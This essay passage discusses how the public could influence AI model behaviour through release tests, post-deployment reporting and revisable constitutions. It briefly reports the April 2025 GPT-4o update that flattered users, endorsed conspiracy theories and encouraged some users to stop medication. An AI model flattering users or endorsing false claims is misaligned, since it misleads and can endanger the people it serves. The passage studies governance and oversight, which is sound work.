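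A feedback model picked because its verdicts match the public's would give the right labels today, but if the assembly changed its mind about political neutrality next year, the model's verdicts would stay the same. The assembly should therefore check how often each candidate's verdicts match its own and whether they change when a principle changes. A model whose verdicts match but don't change would suit only an assembly that never intended to amend its text.

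The developer would still draw up the shortlist, and could reject a popular model as too slow, too expensive or too weak. Bachmann and colleagues warn that technical requirements make it easy for developers to disregard the public altogether when choosing a model's design. One way round this is to let people rule options out instead of picking the winner. The paper mentions the proportional veto core, a voting concept that lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. If 30 per cent of an assembly objected to the same two of ten feedback models, that group could exclude both, and the developer would choose from the rest.

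### Tests before release

An assembly could also leave the training to the developer and decide what the finished model must do. It would write test requests, describe acceptable answers and set a pass mark, and the developer would not release a model that failed. Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on binding metrics and thresholds when a project starts, and to decide at the end whether the system has met them, since the result may be disputable.

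They suggest using the median vote to set a threshold, which makes it harder for extreme or strategic votes to distort the outcome. Suppose five groups propose limits on how often an assistant may give one-sided answers to political questions: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the mean is 4.7 per cent. If the last group raises its figure to 50, the mean rises to 10.7 per cent but the median doesn't change.

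Nobody seems to have given the public a binding test of this kind for a chatbot. Two existing systems include parts of one, but neither gives a community the power to stop a release. *CALMA* (2025) describes Wikibench, which lets a community build an evaluation dataset through discussion and record where its members are uncertain or disagree. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system in which users annotate full conversations with their purpose, notes on the outcome and a satisfaction rating, so that the community's own idea of success guides the evaluation.

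Without a written standard, nobody can show later that a system failed to meet it. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) describes a public-sector system that assigned proposals to themes. The people involved never agreed on a numerical threshold. One of them had hoped that most of the assignments would be right, but conceded that nobody had settled how many that meant. Staff checked examples by eye, political endorsement also counted towards acceptance, and the records don't explain most of what decided it.

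Feedback models' insensitivity to wording matters least when the public helps set the tests a model must pass before release. If the feedback model ignored a principle and the finished model misbehaved as a result, the finished model would fail the test, and the developer would have to find another training method. The public's decision would then affect the outcome even if its wording never changed a preference label.

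An LLM judge with firm defaults could pass answers that break the public's criterion, just as a feedback model can reward them in training. Human marking is practical here because a test needs far fewer judgements than a training set. If five people mark each of 400 answers, 1,000 participants need to mark only two answers each.

Chance limits how finely such a test can distinguish between models. If the pass mark is 95 per cent of 400 answers, a model that behaves acceptably 93 per cent of the time will still pass about 6 tests in 100, so a developer allowed unlimited retakes will eventually pass. The developer could also train the model on the questions, so the assembly would need to keep them secret and write new ones for each attempt. The tests also cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a question that every existing model already answers well gives the public no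 influence, however important the subject.

### Reports after release

Users notice problems that nobody tested for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, and people began to complain online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. About a week later, the company withdrew the update.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this kind of correction systematic. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action. The proposal is modeled on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One case of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusually high number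 of reports after the same vaccine can prompt an investigation. VAERS reports helped establish that the risk after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

Aggregating the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that its complaint database has triggered. Academics who analysed the complaints together did find troubling trends. Whoever collects reports about a public constitution could ask people which principle an answer broke, then look for principles the model breaks repeatedly.

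Reports describe what the model did, so their value doesn't depend on whether the feedback model read the text. Dai and colleagues also argue for collecting them on democratic grounds. Research on public input focuses on the period before release, but consent to government is ongoing, and people need a way to withdraw it after seeing how power is used. An assembly that met once in 2026 can't withdraw consent for people who encounter a model in 2028.

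Reports are poor evidence of how common a problem is. Suppose a model misleads 1,000 users in one group and 2,000 in another, and 5 per cent of those in the first group complain but only 1 per cent of those in the second. The administrator receives 50 reports from the first group and 20 from the second, although the model misled twice as many people in the second. Organised campaigns can also distort the numbers. Some failures may never produce a report. A user who gets a slightly slanted answer about a tax proposal has no way to see that supporters of the other party get a different slant.

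Much depends on who runs the system. A developer can fix the model quickly, but it can also define the problem narrowly or keep the findings to itself. An outside body is more independent, but it sees less, can't change the model, and may run out of money. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of regretted YouTube recommendations in 2020 and 2021 and found that YouTube's algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of them and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had changed anything.

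### Standing revision of the text

The least radical alternative keeps the written constitution and lets the public keep changing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* already describes the Model Spec as an evolving document informed by public feedback, though the company decides what changes. Beltoft and colleagues propose a "living constitution" in which any citizen can suggest a provision or challenge an existing one, and a joint committee of citizens and developers decides.

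Their constitution also records disagreement. A provision is settled if deliberation ends without serious objection, as they expect for most of the text. It is contested if a disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values that evidence can't resolve. The constitution then prints the minority's wording beside the main wording, with equal standing. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open, for example where the law differs between the countries where a model operates.

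This would have preserved much of what the 2023 exercise discarded. Its two opposing statements on liberty and the common good could have appeared together as a contested provision if each had an identifiable group behind it. Later assemblies could also have seen which groups kept losing.

Beltoft and colleagues mention three ways a model could act on two conflicting wordings. It could present both positions, follow the main wording by default while offering the other as a setting, or decline and refer the matter to a person. They leave the choice to training and deployment, so in practice the developer would often decide.

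Their simulation scored only the document and ran for 100 rounds. In each round, 20 of the 1,000 citizens proposed a provision, and a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens voted on whether it was harmful. Honest members judged correctly 85 per cent of the time. The process passed if at least 90 per cent of adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95 per cent of runs. It still passed when 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions, and when 80 per cent were instead flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement.

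These figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that honest members make mistakes independently, so a committee of 50 honest members would admit fewer than one harmful proposal in 100 million. If they all made the same mistakes, they would admit 15 in 100. The simulation also gives each provision a fixed label, harmful or harmless, but the contested provisions in a real constitution are often those where people disagree about what counts as harm.

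The developers' seats are the other weak point. The simulation assumes that developers are always honest, so adding developers always makes the process safer. When at least three quarters of the citizens were hostile, the median share of harmless provisions was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats and 100 per cent if they held three quarters. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers so many seats reduces citizens' real power. The simulation does not model a company that uses its seats to protect its business.

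It does give a useful warning about workload. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and the 20 new proposals took up all of that capacity before anyone had challenged an existing provision. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77 per cent of the harmless proposals had made it into the text.

AI agents could help citizens keep up. Anthis and colleagues compared three ways for 746 people to influence a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part themselves. But in 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier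 or less cooperative, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models. So a citizen's influence would depend partly on which company's model represented them.

Of the six ways to move or extend public input, standing revision does the least to address feedback models' insensitivity to wording, because it produces only text. Most amendments will be small changes to familiar provisions, the kind that safety judges were most likely to miss. Repeated revision at least gives the public more chances to notice that an amendment had no effect.

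Amendments take effect sooner if the text goes into the model's prompt. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that communities maintain a shared pool of prompts for public services, with the right to veto and quarantine contested prompts. Its pilot uses the same model and the same 50 short planning dilemmas throughout, changing only how the prompts are chosen. The paper presents the pilot as an illustration and makes no claim about general effects.

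### Comparing the stages

| What the public does | What it decides | Who can override it | How to check its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges answers | Which answer is better in a sample of cases | The developer, by choosing the cases, filtering the raters or adding other training data | Train a second copy with the public's choices on one subject reversed |
| Sets weights | How much each principle counts | The developer, by rescaling the scores; a feedback model that scores every principle alike | Change one weight, keep the rest fixed, and count the labels and answers that change |
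| Chooses the feedback model | Whose default preferences shape the labels | The developer, by drawing up the shortlist or replacing the model later | Compare the chosen model's labels with the runner-up's, and check that the training data came from the chosen one |
| Writes tests | What a model must do before release | The developer, by retaking the test, waiving a result or calling a change a minor update | See whether any model failed and what the developer changed afterwards |
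| Reports problems | Which failures become visible | Whoever runs the reporting system, and a developer with no duty to act | Trace each pattern of reports to a change or a published refusal |
| Revises the text | What the constitution says and where people disagree | The committee, and then the feedback model | Amend one provision, retrain, and test cases on which the old and new wording differ |

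### Who decides after the public has decided

Each move leaves the developer with new choices. He and colleagues divide constitutional training into making rules, interpreting them, and enforcing them by updating the model to behave accordingly. Citizens who write principles take part in the first step and leave the other two to the developer. If they judge cases, they also take part in interpretation, but the developer still selects the cases and controls the training. If they set weights, the developer still chooses the scale.

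This discretion does more damage at some stages than at others. The developer's later choices can undo a public decision, so public input works best late in the process. The developer's freedom to choose its methods does no harm if a release test follows all the training, because the result still has to satisfy the public. Early public decisions have other advantages. Citizens who don't want an assistant in primary schools should be able to refuse it before anyone builds it. By the time of a release test, the money spent on a model will put pressure on everyone to approve it.

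The public's decisions at later stages also need protection. A rule that applied only to new models would not have covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which changed the behaviour of an existing product. The developer would therefore have to commit to repeating the public tests whenever an update changed the model's behaviour by more than an agreed amount. Before the exercise, it would also need to state which subjects the public controls and on what grounds it may refuse a decision, since it could otherwise cite "technical reasons" to refuse any decision. It could promise to investigate when complaints about a principle passed a set level, and to publish its answer within a fixed time.

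Who settles these terms is a political question. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should also decide how much weight each group gets at each stage, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override collective input. But somebody must choose the council. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because the authority that would make a founding process legitimate can't exist before the founding. An elected legislature is the most obvious solution, since it already has authority that no company gave it.

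Other proposals bypass legislatures. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of companies and national governments. They point out that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would judge the companies against risk thresholds the companies define. A public release test would have the same weakness if the developer chose the pass mark. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Austin cites polling in which 57 per cent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation of AI, but complains that nobody in the federal government seems willing to stop the companies.

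Coyne responds to doubts about independence by arguing that organisations can create bodies with authority over them, as governments do with independent agencies. But a company that creates such a body voluntarily can usually abolish it, so it should make the commitment to somebody outside the company. As a precedent, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). These included a duty for directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. None of the terms the group describes gives citizens a say over how a model behaves, but a company could promise in the same written form to honour public release tests. The attorneys general could ask for concessions because OpenAI needed their permission. A citizens' assembly has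 nothing comparable to withhold unless a law requires its approval or the company badly wants to use its name.
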